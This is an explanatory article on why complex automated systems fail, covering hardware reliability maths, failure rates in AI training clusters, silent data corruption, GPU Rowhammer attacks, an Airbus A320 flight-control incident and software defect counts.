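# How increasingly complex automated systems fail: hardware faults, software flaws and adversaries

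## The three concerns and the terms they use

An automated system is a machine that, once started, performs a task without a person directing each step. Examples range from toasters and thermostats to aircraft autopilots, self-driving cars, share-trading programs and missile defences. Many writers call the more capable ones "autonomous", though they disagree about which machines qualify.

Harder tasks call for more elaborate machines, and engineers, soldiers and regulators have long worried about what the elaboration brings with it. Three of their concerns can be put as claims that evidence could support or refute:

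- A machine with more parts has more chances of breaking down.
- A machine with more code has more bugs, and more flaws that somebody can use against its owner.
- An adversary confronts a machine with situations that nobody designed it for.

The hardware claim holds only between machines whose parts are of similar quality, since a hundred excellent parts may outlast ten poor ones. It also needs qualifying for machines in which a spare part takes over when its twin breaks, because the spare adds to the repairs but makes the whole machine stop less often. The software claim would be false if programmers' mistakes per line fell as fast as their programs grew. The adversary claim would be false if machines failed no more often when facing an adversary than in ordinary use.

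### Where the concerns come from

All three concerns appear in Scharre (2016), *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Paul Scharre had led the working group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. His 2016 report gives five reasons why a complex automated system may act in ways its operators do not expect.

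He puts hardware and software together under "malfunctions and bugs". As a system becomes more complex, he writes, "the sheer number of mechanical parts and lines of code grows", and each addition can break or contain a mistake. His other causes of failure are unforeseen interactions between elements of the system, behaviour too opaque for even trained operators to follow, unforeseen interactions with the environment, and hacking by an enemy. Besides breaking into a computer, hacking here includes spoofing, which means feeding a machine false data, and "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour.

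A later chapter explains why adversaries deserve separate treatment. Everyone who runs a nuclear power plant or a spacecraft wants it to work, but a weapon operates among people who want it to fail. These adversaries hide information, force the other side to act quickly, and field their own machines, whose reactions the other side has not been able to test.

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) apply the same concerns to nuclear forces. They attribute both bugs and hacking to the software that complex automated systems generally run on. Their most difficult case is an uncrewed, nuclear-armed aircraft. The owner could lose control of it through a technical malfunction or an unforeseen event in its surroundings, and a hacker could in principle take it over, with nobody on board to disable it by hand. An owner with rivals can be only so cautious, because its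 nuclear force must always be ready to fire as well as never fire by accident.

These three groups condense longer lists. The US policy of 2012 defined failure by naming about eleven possible causes, and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the January 2023 revision repeats them. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) also uses three groups, but it puts broken hardware and buggy software in one group and malicious attacks and unexpected inputs in separate groups.

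| Concern | Scharre's reasons | US policy, as Human Rights Watch quotes it | Bagchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Malfunctions | Malfunctions | Natural failures, such as ageing |
| Software | Bugs | Software coding errors | Natural failures, such as bugs |
| Adversaries and unforeseen situations | Hacking, spoofing, behavioural hacking; interactions with the environment | Cyber attacks, supply-chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing, decoys, other countermeasures; unanticipated situations | Malicious failures; unexpected inputs |
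| Outside the three | Interactions between elements; opacity | Human error; human-machine interaction failures; degraded communications | Misconfiguration; contention for shared resources; planned downtime |

The third row covers both unforeseen situations and adversaries, but unforeseen situations can arise without an adversary. Scharre recounts that the computers on eight F-22 fighters failed when the planes crossed the international date line, a situation that testing had not covered. The claim about adversaries is therefore best read as a claim about what an opponent adds to the surprises a system already faces.

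The bottom row matters more, since a person who checked only for broken parts, bugs and adversaries would miss everything in it. Opacity is one example. In June 2009 the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Within eleven seconds they correctly understood that they had lost their speed readings. The aircraft was flying normally and there was no emergency, but they then misread its behaviour and stalled it. The crash killed all 228 people on board. Scharre classes the frozen sensors as a rare but non-serious fault, which does not explain the crash by itself. He puts part of the blame on poor interfaces and on automated processes that the crew could not see into.

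People also make different kinds of errors when they work with a machine that is usually reliable. Horowitz and colleagues cite flight-simulator experiments in which participants using very good but imperfect automation tended to miss problems it did not flag, and to follow it even when their own training suggested danger. An inventory of parts and code would not reveal these errors, or a conflict between two parts that each work correctly.

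### Faults, errors and failures

Bagchi and colleagues discuss drones that carry medical supplies to places with poor roads. Suppose such a drone has one routine that makes it land when the battery runs low, and another that makes it climb when it detects people underneath. Both routines work as their programmers intended, but if the battery runs low over a crowded market, together they may keep the drone hovering until it runs out of power and falls.

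The standard vocabulary for such events comes from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats faults, errors and failures as the three threats to a system people rely on. A fault is a defect in a part or in code, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault causes, and a failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside the system.

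If a programmer confuses feet with metres in a routine that the drone uses only at high-altitude clinics, the mistake is a fault, and it may lie dormant for years. When the routine runs, the flight computer stores a false height, which is an error. If the drone then releases its package far above the ground, it has failed. A worn motor bearing can start the same sequence by shaking the motion sensor until the computer has a false value for the drone's tilt.

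The sequence can stop at either step. A fault in a routine that never runs causes no error, and an error causes no failure if the computer compares the height with a second sensor and discards the bad value. Avižienis and colleagues list four means of achieving dependability. Prevention keeps faults out of the system, removal finds and eliminates those that get in, tolerance keeps the system working despite the rest, and forecasting estimates how many remain and what they may do.

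People also differ over what counts as wrong behaviour. The 2012 US policy quoted in the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) report *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) counts a system as failing when it cannot perform "as intended or designed". Scharre considers only what the operator intended. Suppose a thief broadcasts a false satellite signal and the drone follows its program into the thief's yard. The hardware and software have worked correctly, but by Scharre's standard the drone has failed. His standard is more useful for the adversary concern, because adversaries often get what they want from machines that are working correctly.

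UNIDIR also distinguishes failures from accidents, which are failures that harm people nobody meant to harm. Most of the drone's failures would only delay a delivery, so a count of accidents will understate how often a system fails.

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can deliberately use to make a system do what its owner does not want. If the drone obeys a landing command from any radio that uses the right format, it has a vulnerability, even though it may fly safely for years before anyone sends that command. Many bugs are of no use to an attacker, and some vulnerabilities involve no coding mistake. For example, if the drone always halts for an obstacle, a thief can stop it by standing in its way.

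### Complexity and operating conditions

Complexity here means the number of parts, lines of code and possible interactions within a system and between the system and its surroundings. Possible interactions grow faster than the number of parts. Among *n* components there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a drone with 20 components has 190 pairs and one with 40 has 780. Doubling the components roughly quadruples the pairs, and this count leaves out groups of three or more. Scharre argues that the environment must be counted too. The same drone is harder to operate over a city than over an empty plain because it can interact with more things there.

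Operating conditions are the places, inputs and circumstances for which designers built and tested a system. Engineers of self-driving cars call these the "operational design domain". The drone's operating conditions might be daylight, temperatures above freezing, winds below ten metres a second and surveyed landing sites. A failure within these conditions points to a fault or a gap in testing, but outside them the drone may fail even when no part is faulty.

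### Probability and consequence

Risk has two components, the probability of failure and its consequence, and the three claims concern only the probability. Scharre defines the probability of failure as the likelihood that a system will depart from its operator's intentions in a particular environment. The consequence is the damage the system could do before the operator corrects it or it stops. The US Department of Defense's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also aims to minimise both.

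Proving that complex machines fail more often would not prove that they are more dangerous, because danger also depends on how much harm a failure causes. A toaster may fail more often than a self-driving car and still be much safer. The same car, with the same chance of a steering fault, is less dangerous on a closed track than in a crowded street. Adding a part can even increase the chance of a failure while reducing the danger. An automatic parachute, for example, is another part of a drone that can break, but it makes a fall much less harmful.

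Small probabilities of failure also mislead when a system is used many times, because the expected number of failures is the probability of failure on each occasion multiplied by the number of occasions. Scharre imagines a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking friendly forces at each encounter. A major campaign can involve millions of encounters, and the weapon would strike friendly forces about 100 times in each million, even though a policymaker might reasonably find its 99.99 per cent safety rate reassuring.

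This multiplication requires a reliable probability, which may not exist for rare failures. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher estimates coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for some 300 years and expected to lose only one. It lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 missions after *Challenger*, which Scharre says suggests that the engineers were closer to the truth.

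### When complexity prevents failures

Scharre grants the main point against these concerns. Simple automated systems are brittle, meaning that they follow their instructions even when circumstances have made those instructions wrong. A more sophisticated system can account for more variables and so handle more situations. Its extra sensors and code may therefore prevent some old failures as well as introduce new ones.

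Adding complexity so that a system can handle more conditions reduces its overall failure rate only if the failures this prevents were more frequent than the ones it introduces. In an invented example, a simple drone meets weather outside its operating conditions on 5 per cent of flights and fails on half of those. Internal faults cause 0.5 per cent of the remaining flights to fail, so its overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.005, or about 3 per cent. An improved model can handle most of the bad weather, so only 1 per cent of flights fall outside its operating conditions, but its added complexity doubles the rate of internal failure to 1 per cent. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.5 per cent, which is half that of the simple drone.

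In a mild climate the result reverses. If bad weather exceeds the simple drone's limits on only 0.2 per cent of flights, and the improved one's on 0.04 per cent, the simple drone fails about 0.6 per cent of the time and the improved one about 1 per cent. Operators can also lose the gain in reliability, because they will send a drone that copes with high winds out in them more often.

Despite their warnings, Horowitz and colleagues write that automation has improved safety and reliability in airliners and nuclear power plants, and they expect that careful uses of it could make accidents with nuclear weapons less likely. Scharre argues that a complex system may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, and he rejects the common view that such systems are simply unpredictable. But nobody can confirm the system's behaviour under all conditions, so its operators are less sure where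 the safe range ends.

An opponent changes the risk calculation. In the drone example, weather determined how many flights fell outside the operating conditions, and the operator could learn that share from past records. A thief who knows the limits of those conditions can make the next flight fall outside them, even if the weather rarely would.

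## Hardware: more parts, more ways to fail

Suppose a delivery drone stays in the air only if its motor, battery and flight computer all work. If each has a 99 per cent chance of lasting the flight, and they fail independently, the chance that all three last is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97 per cent, so the drone is less reliable than any one of its parts.

Reliability engineers call this a series system, after light bulbs wired in a row, where one dead bulb darkens the whole string. If a machine has *n* parts that must all work, and the parts work with probabilities *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the reliability of the machine is their product:

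*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

A machine with 1,000 parts, each 99.99 per cent reliable, works 90.5 per cent of the time. With 10,000 such parts, it works only 36.8 per cent of the time. To bring the larger machine up to 99 per cent, its maker would have to cut each part's chance of failure from one in 10,000 to about one in a million.

### When failure rates add

The same rule applies to machines that run continuously. A part that fails at a constant rate λ survives for a time *t* with probability e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying these probabilities adds the exponents, so the failure rate of the whole machine is the sum of the rates of its parts. A machine with *n* identical parts therefore fails on average *n* times as often as a single part, and its mean time to failure, which is one divided by the rate, is 1/*n* as long.

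*MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for AI data centres, cites an estimate that among 100,000 network links that each last five years on average, the first fails after about 26 minutes. That figure is five years, or about 43,800 hours, divided by 100,000.

The rule assumes that parts fail independently. If they tend to fail together, a series system is more reliable than the rule predicts. In the extreme case, where one power surge causes every failure, all 10,000 parts work or fail together, and the machine is as reliable as a single part. The rule also assumes constant failure rates, but new parts often fail early from manufacturing defects, and old ones wear out.

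### The rule in AI training clusters

Data centres that train AI models offer a good test, because they contain thousands of nearly identical parts and their operators log every stoppage. Graphics processing units (GPUs), usually eight to a server, do most of the arithmetic. Each GPU processes a share of the training data and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change. The GPUs then combine these changes, called gradients, before any GPU starts the next step. If one GPU stops, all the others have to wait, so the cluster is a series system.

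Meta's training of the language model Llama 3 is the best-known case. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The individual parts were quite reliable, with an average of one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the interval between Meta's hardware failures as 2.78 hours, but that figure is based on all 466 interruptions, including 47 planned ones.

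In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) analysed 11 months of records from two other Meta clusters, with 24,000 GPUs between them. Above about 32 GPUs, the mean time to failure fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of GPUs, as the series rule predicts. They report 47.7 days for jobs on 8 GPUs and 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024, and they project 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for 131,072. The projections are inconsistent with the 1,024-GPU figure, because they match a rate of 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day, which would give a job of that size about 29 hours between failures. The general trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single figure.

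Hardware failures disrupt large jobs the most. They hit only 0.2 per cent of the jobs on the larger of the two clusters, but those jobs accounted for 18.7 per cent of the cluster's running time.

A newer paper from Meta, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports that a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, against about 3.8 for Llama 3. Meta's engineers had fixed particular faults in GPU computation and isolated misbehaving chips, which moved such faults from the most common cause of interruptions to the fourth. Faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory were now the most common cause, accounting for 23 per cent of interruptions.

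At 100,000 GPUs, however, the reported rate is one failure every 18 minutes. Scaling up the rate from the 32,000-GPU job would give one about every 50 minutes. The larger cluster spans several buildings and needs more layers of network equipment. This may account for some of the difference, because the number of GPUs is only a rough measure of the number of parts.

Lablup, a Korean software company, and its partners recorded 17 failure events in 55 days on a much smaller cluster of 63 servers with 504 newer GPUs (*From Detection to Recovery*, 2026). The table converts all these results to a common rate, assuming eight GPUs per server where the sources give only the number of GPUs.

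| Cluster | GPUs | Stoppages or failures per 1,000 servers a day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup | 504 | 4.9 | 3.2 days |
| Kokolis and colleagues, first cluster | 16,000 | 6.5 | 1.8 hours (projected for one job on 16,384) |
| Kokolis and colleagues, second cluster | 8,000 | 2.3 | Jobs of many sizes |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 32,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 hours |
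| Salpekar and colleagues | 100,000 | 6.4 | 18 minutes |

The operators counted failures slightly differently, so small differences in the third column mean little. Still, the rates are all within a factor of three of each other, while the number of GPUs varies by a factor of 200. The number of parts therefore explains most of the difference in how often these clusters stop, and the quality and use of the parts explain the rest. The two clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied share a design, yet one failed almost three times as often per server, possibly because its workloads were harder on the GPUs.

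Failures also concentrate in a few bad machines, which the simple rule does not account for. Operators at Lablup repeatedly excluded certain servers from large jobs, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. Some of the excluded servers were slow rather than broken, but one slow server delays all the others at each step. Finding and removing such machines can improve a cluster more than slightly improving every part.

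Larger training jobs have to recover more often, and each recovery takes longer. Restarting a job means finding a replacement machine, reconnecting all the GPUs and loading saved work. Salpekar and colleagues report that reconnection alone took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 per cent, are spent on useful training.

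They raised this to 80 per cent by dividing the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others continue. GPUs fail as often as before, but each failure stalls the whole cluster for about 3 minutes instead of 10.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers usually address the series rule with redundancy, which means adding duplicate parts so that the machine no longer needs every one to work. If two computers run the same calculation and get different answers, something is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which computer is at fault. With three computers, a voting circuit can accept the answer that at least two give.

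Suppose each computer fails independently with probability *p* during a flight. A two-out-of-three arrangement fails if exactly two computers fail, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three do, which has probability *p*³. The sum is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 1 per cent, the arrangement fails on about 0.03 per cent of flights, and a single computer fails more than 30 times as often.

This calculation depends on the computers failing independently, and often they do not. One flooded compartment or faulty power supply can disable all three, and so can a flaw that all three copies of a program share. Engineers commonly allow for this with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from shared causes and that a shared cause always disables every unit. The failure probability of the arrangement is then approximately

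β*p* + 3[(1 − β)*p*]²

If β is 10 per cent and *p* is still 1 per cent, shared causes contribute 0.1 per cent and independent failures about 0.024 per cent. The total is about 0.12 per cent, four times the earlier figure, and shared causes account for four-fifths of it.

Adding more computers hardly helps. A three-out-of-five arrangement would fail 0.001 per cent of the time if its units failed independently, but with the same β it fails about 0.1 per cent of the time. The failure probability cannot drop below β*p* however many units the designers add, so with a β of 10 per cent, redundancy can reduce it at most tenfold. Designers then gain more from reducing β, for instance by giving each computer its own power supply or placing the computers in different parts of the aircraft.

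The model is crude, since some shared causes disable only two units out of three. Its main weakness in practice is that β is hard to estimate, because failures from shared causes are so rare that most operators have seen few of their own.

The voting circuit can also fail, and the arrangement cannot work without it. If the voter fails 0.1 per cent of the time, the arrangement fails about 0.13 per cent of the time, even if the computers' failures have no shared causes. If the voter is as unreliable as each computer, the arrangement is slightly worse than one computer alone. Designers therefore keep voters and switches much simpler than the units they supervise.

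Redundancy without repair also loses its advantage over time. With three units running, the first failure comes on average after a third of one unit's mean life, and the second comes on average half a mean life later. Two-out-of-three voting needs two working units, so it lasts on average only five-sixths as long as a single unit. It is more reliable than a single unit on a flight of a few hours, after which mechanics can replace whatever broke, but less reliable in a machine that nobody will service for decades.

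Duplicating hardware also more than doubles a system's chip area and energy use, according to *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024), a study of protection for self-driving vehicles and drones. Carmakers still duplicate some hardware. Tesla's self-driving chip, for example, contains two copies of all its processing logic.

Cluster operators mostly keep a smaller number of spares and switch them in when something breaks. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes a machine with 9,216 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and 2,304 host computers that control them. If each host were available 99.9 per cent of the time, then by the series rule all 2,304 would be available together only about 10 per cent of the time. Google divides the machine into 144 blocks of 16 hosts, and on the same assumption about two blocks would be out of service at any moment. Four large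 jobs together need 128 blocks, which leaves 16 spares. Switches with tiny moving mirrors redirect the optical links so that any block can replace another.

Network designers duplicate parts whose failure would cut off many others. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where about 0.05 per cent of the switches connecting racks of servers suffered a critical error or crash each month. Alibaba connects its servers to two such switches, so the failure of one does not isolate them.

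### Wrong answers without an alarm

Spare parts help only when someone or something detects the failure. Some faulty chips return wrong results with no crash or error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

One cause of failure is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Radiation and changes in temperature can flip bits even in a chip with no lasting defect. The effect depends on which bit flips. Many AI systems store each number in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and seven give its digits. Flipping the last digit bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, while flipping the top exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

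Permanent defects in a processor can also cause wrong answers. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild and colleagues at Google, 2021) reported a few defective processor cores in every several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit and colleagues at Meta, 2021) described a core that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as zero, when the correct answer, rounded down, is 156. A program used the result as the size of a file, treated the file as empty and skipped it, so data disappeared without any visible hardware failure.

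Factory tests do not catch all such chips. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases in large training runs to hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough wear. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), the heavy workloads of AI training can trigger defects in marginal chips that would probably pass a manufacturer's stress tests.

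Researchers know less about what the wrong results look like. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that some earlier experiments used software to insert errors in patterns the experimenters had assumed. Such experiments may give a poor picture of what a defective GPU does. For the 2026 paper, researchers instead simulated faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU, for three million simulator-hours in total.

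Operators now encounter silent corruption regularly. *Gemini* (2023) reported that Google expected it to affect training every week or two. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions to it, or 1.4 per cent. In the later runs on 32,000 GPUs, numerical problems and silent corruption together caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 per cent. The second figure covers a broader category, and better detection may explain part of the rise, because Kokolis and colleagues found that adding a new health check to a cluster tended to raise its apparent failure rate.

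All 37 of those interruptions came from seven servers, and engineers took between several hours and several days to investigate them. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters of the model's 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress tests to identify GPUs that miscalculated only with certain types of data. The source of an error is hard to find because the GPUs combine their gradients at every step, so one corrupted gradient changes the model on every machine.

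### How neural networks respond to corrupted numbers

A neural network can absorb many small errors because each parameter only slightly affects the result, but some errors cause lasting damage. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) studied training faults in language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Some faults looked like harmless numerical noise. Others caused brief jumps in the model's error, produced invalid values that spread through later calculations, or left parameters permanently different from those of a fault-free run.

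The initial size of an error doesn't reliably predict how much harm it will do. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes large deviations that faded as training continued, and other errors that biased later updates and did lasting damage. People usually notice a huge value because it disrupts training at once, but a slightly wrong one may remain in the model and could worsen its performance without anyone suspecting the hardware. Counts of interruptions therefore probably understate how often silent corruption does harm.

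The danger also depends on where in a machine the error occurs. The *VAP* study inserted errors into the software of a simulated drone and a self-driving system. In the drone, errors in the stages that interpret sensor data made the mission fail at most 3.6 per cent of the time. The average failure rate for errors in planning and control was more than twice the average for the sensing stages. In the driving software, errors in the last two control programs affected the final output 71 and 80 per cent of the time.

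The sensing stages process thousands of measurements at once, so one wrong value usually makes little difference. Control software handles only a few numbers and sends them almost directly to the brakes or steering. A wrong number there can turn a command to slow down into a command to speed up. The study therefore recommends duplicate hardware for planning and control, and cheaper software checks for the sensing stages.

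### The Airbus A320 flight computer

This kind of error may have affected the controls of a JetBlue Airbus A320 that suddenly pitched and lost height on 30 October 2025, while flying from Cancún to Newark. FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports that US investigators found 22 people on board were injured. The crew diverted to Tampa, Florida, where at least 15 passengers went to hospital.

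Airbus analysed the incident and concluded that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls, according to Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320*. On 28 November the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a directive requiring airlines to address the problem. According to Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*, the malfunction was in the Elevator and Aileron Computer, which converts the pilots' stick movements into movements of the control surfaces.

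Airlines had to make the change before each aircraft's next normal flight. SDNA's *«Σταματήστε αμέσως τις πτήσεις»* cites an estimate from industry sources that it affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. On about two-thirds of them, mechanics could reinstall an earlier version of the software in around two hours. According to early reports, several hundred others might need new hardware.

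The repair suggests that software contributed to this incident along with hardware. An older program does not shield a chip from radiation, so the earlier software presumably handled corrupted data more safely. In that case, radiation would have caused the fault, and a weakness in the newer software would have let the resulting error move the aircraft. The companies disagreed about who was responsible. Thales, which makes the computer, said that the computer met Airbus's specifications and that the software in question was not Thales's responsibility.

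Airbus said only that radiation "may corrupt" the data. A flipped bit usually leaves no physical trace, because the memory works normally once the program overwrites the bit. Investigators often have to infer that radiation was the cause by ruling out other causes. In this case, the evidence for radiation is weaker than the evidence that the aircraft pitched without a command from its pilots.

### Deliberate bit flips

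Radiation flips bits at random, but an attacker can target particular areas of memory. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in closely packed rows. Reading the same rows many times in quick succession can make charge leak from neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer.

*GPUHammer* (2025) showed that Rowhammer works on a GPU. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, at the University of Toronto, produced eight bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a GPU for workstations and servers. They then used single flips to damage image-recognition networks that another user was running on the same GPU. One flip in the exponent of one parameter could reduce a network's accuracy from about 80 per cent to below 1 per cent.

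A random flip would rarely do so much harm, because changing most bits in a network has little effect. The attack requires access to the same physical GPU as the victim, which limits it mainly to shared machines. Attackers who deceive a machine's sensors do not need such access.

### What the defences cost and what they miss

Error-correcting memory would have stopped the single flips in *GPUHammer*. It stores extra check bits with each block of data, and when a bit flips, the pattern of mismatched checks shows which bit to flip back. A common version adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. It corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two, but it can miss three or more. Error correction was optional on the A6000, and switching it on reduced usable memory by about 6 per cent and slowed AI programs by up to 10 per cent.

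Error-correcting memory protects only stored data. If a processor calculates 2 + 2 as 5, the memory will faithfully preserve the 5.

Checkpoints limit the damage from parts that stop. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a job's state, from which the job can resume after a failure. Saving too rarely loses a lot of work at each failure, and saving too often wastes time on the saving itself. If each save takes time *w*, saves are Δ apart, and the mean time to failure is *M*, the fraction of time lost is about

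*w*/Δ + Δ/(2*M*)

The second term arises because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when Δ = √(2wM), a classic result that Kokolis and colleagues use. With Llama 3's 3.1 hours between interruptions and saves that take 5 minutes, the best interval between saves is 43 minutes and the loss is about 23 per cent, before counting restart time. If a save takes 10 seconds, the best interval is 8 minutes and the loss is about 4 per cent.

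Faster saving therefore makes a large difference. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* puts the cost of hourly checkpoints on a 512-GPU cluster at more than $4,000 a day. ByteDance's engineers keep backup copies on other machines in the cluster so they don't have to fetch them from remote storage. They save after every training step, which slows training by less than 0.9 per cent. They report that one three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 per cent of its time on useful work.

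A checkpoint alone does not protect against silent corruption, because the saved copy may already contain the wrong numbers. Operators have to discover the error and then find a copy saved before it occurred. To do that, they need some form of cross-check, which compares a result with a second calculation.

The simplest cross-check is to run the calculation again. This catches a passing bit flip, but a defective circuit may give the same wrong answer twice. Google's newest TPUs avoid this by repeating a random sample of operations on a different part of the vector unit when that part would otherwise be idle. The check does not slow the chip, and according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, it has found defective chips that every other test missed. But because it checks only a sample of operations, it can miss a rare error for a long time.

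Google also repeats whole training steps when a result looks suspicious. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps and that 6 per cent of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or about 15 corrupted steps in every 100,000. This count excludes corruption that never looked suspicious. Most of the alarms were false, but checking them took little computation.

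Altenbernd and colleagues likewise look for harmful updates and recompute the latest step when they find one. This limited the damage in their experiments, though their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the largest Llama 3 model.

Checksums can test a calculation without repeating all of it. Most of a neural network's running time goes to multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If *A* times *B* gives *C*, adding the rows of *A* together into a single row and multiplying that row by *B* should give the same result as adding the rows of *C* together. A mismatch indicates an error, and the check takes far less work than a second full multiplication.

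However, AI systems save time and memory by storing numbers with only two or three significant digits, so the two sums differ slightly even on perfect hardware. The check has to tolerate differences of that size. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that this rounding can hide real corruption, and that hardware faults often change a result by much less than the flipped bit would suggest. Operators can catch more of these small errors by running the same calculation on two separate chips and comparing every bit, if the calculation always gives identical results on healthy hardware. Checking a whole training run this way would take roughly twice as many chips, so Meta's engineers use such repeatable calculations to test individual servers.

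## Software bugs: why size defeats testing

Running a calculation on two chips will expose a defective chip but not a defective program, because both chips will give the same wrong answer if the code is wrong.

Hardware can fail because bearings wear down or radiation flips bits, but a program does not change with age. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software faults exist from the start of a system's life. Every software failure therefore begins with a mistake in design or coding, which does no harm until an input triggers it.

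A program's failure rate is still meaningful, because nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will arrive. If a fraction *p* of inputs triggers a fault, the probability of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A flight-control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 36,000 inputs an hour. If one input in a billion triggers a fault, the program will fail about once every 28,000 hours.

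Design faults also occur in hardware, so replacing a program with circuits does not necessarily help. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a pure hardware version may be just as hard to check if it has to do equally complicated things. Software worsens the problem mainly by making complicated functions easy to add.

### Counting the defects

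Scharre takes his figures for software defects from Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete*. The industry average is 15 to 50 defects per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has in some cases reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code. At the lower rates, 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 defects, and at the industry average, 300,000 to 1 million.

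The edition Scharre cites dates from 2004, and programmers' tools have changed considerably since then. Newer figures tend to measure something else. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports that a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns produced 13.56 alerts per 1,000 lines of human-written code. Some alerts are false, and many mistakes trigger no alert, so this figure cannot replace McConnell's even though it looks similar.

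Multiplying a defect density by a program's length also assumes that defects grow in proportion to size, and there is little industry-wide data to test that assumption. Density could rise with size, because the number of possible interactions between parts grows faster than the number of parts. It could also fall if large programs contain more routine code or get more thorough testing.

Development practices can affect the number of defects in a program more than its size does. A program of 500,000 lines with 15 defects per 1,000 lines has 7,500 defects, while one of 20 million lines with 0.1 per 1,000 has only 2,000. The rule that more code means more bugs is most reliable for programs written and tested with similar care.

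The number of defects in a program is also a poor guide to how often it fails. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Testers will almost never find a fault like that. But a program with 1,000 such faults would fail about every five years, and 5,000 machines running it would have about 1,000 failures a year in total.

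### Too many cases to try

If testers could try every input, they would find every fault. A program that takes just two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take 585 years. A third 32-bit number would raise that to 2.5 trillion years.

Most real programs also store information between inputs, so the same input can have different effects at different times. In a 2015 report that Scharre quotes, the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist concluded that autonomous software has too many combinations of states for anyone to test them all.

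Engineers in other fields can often test a few extreme cases and infer the rest. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this inference is not valid for software, because a tiny change in input can send a program down a different path. A drone's software may work at heights of 30 and 40 metres but fail at 35 because a programmer wrote a faulty special case for that height.

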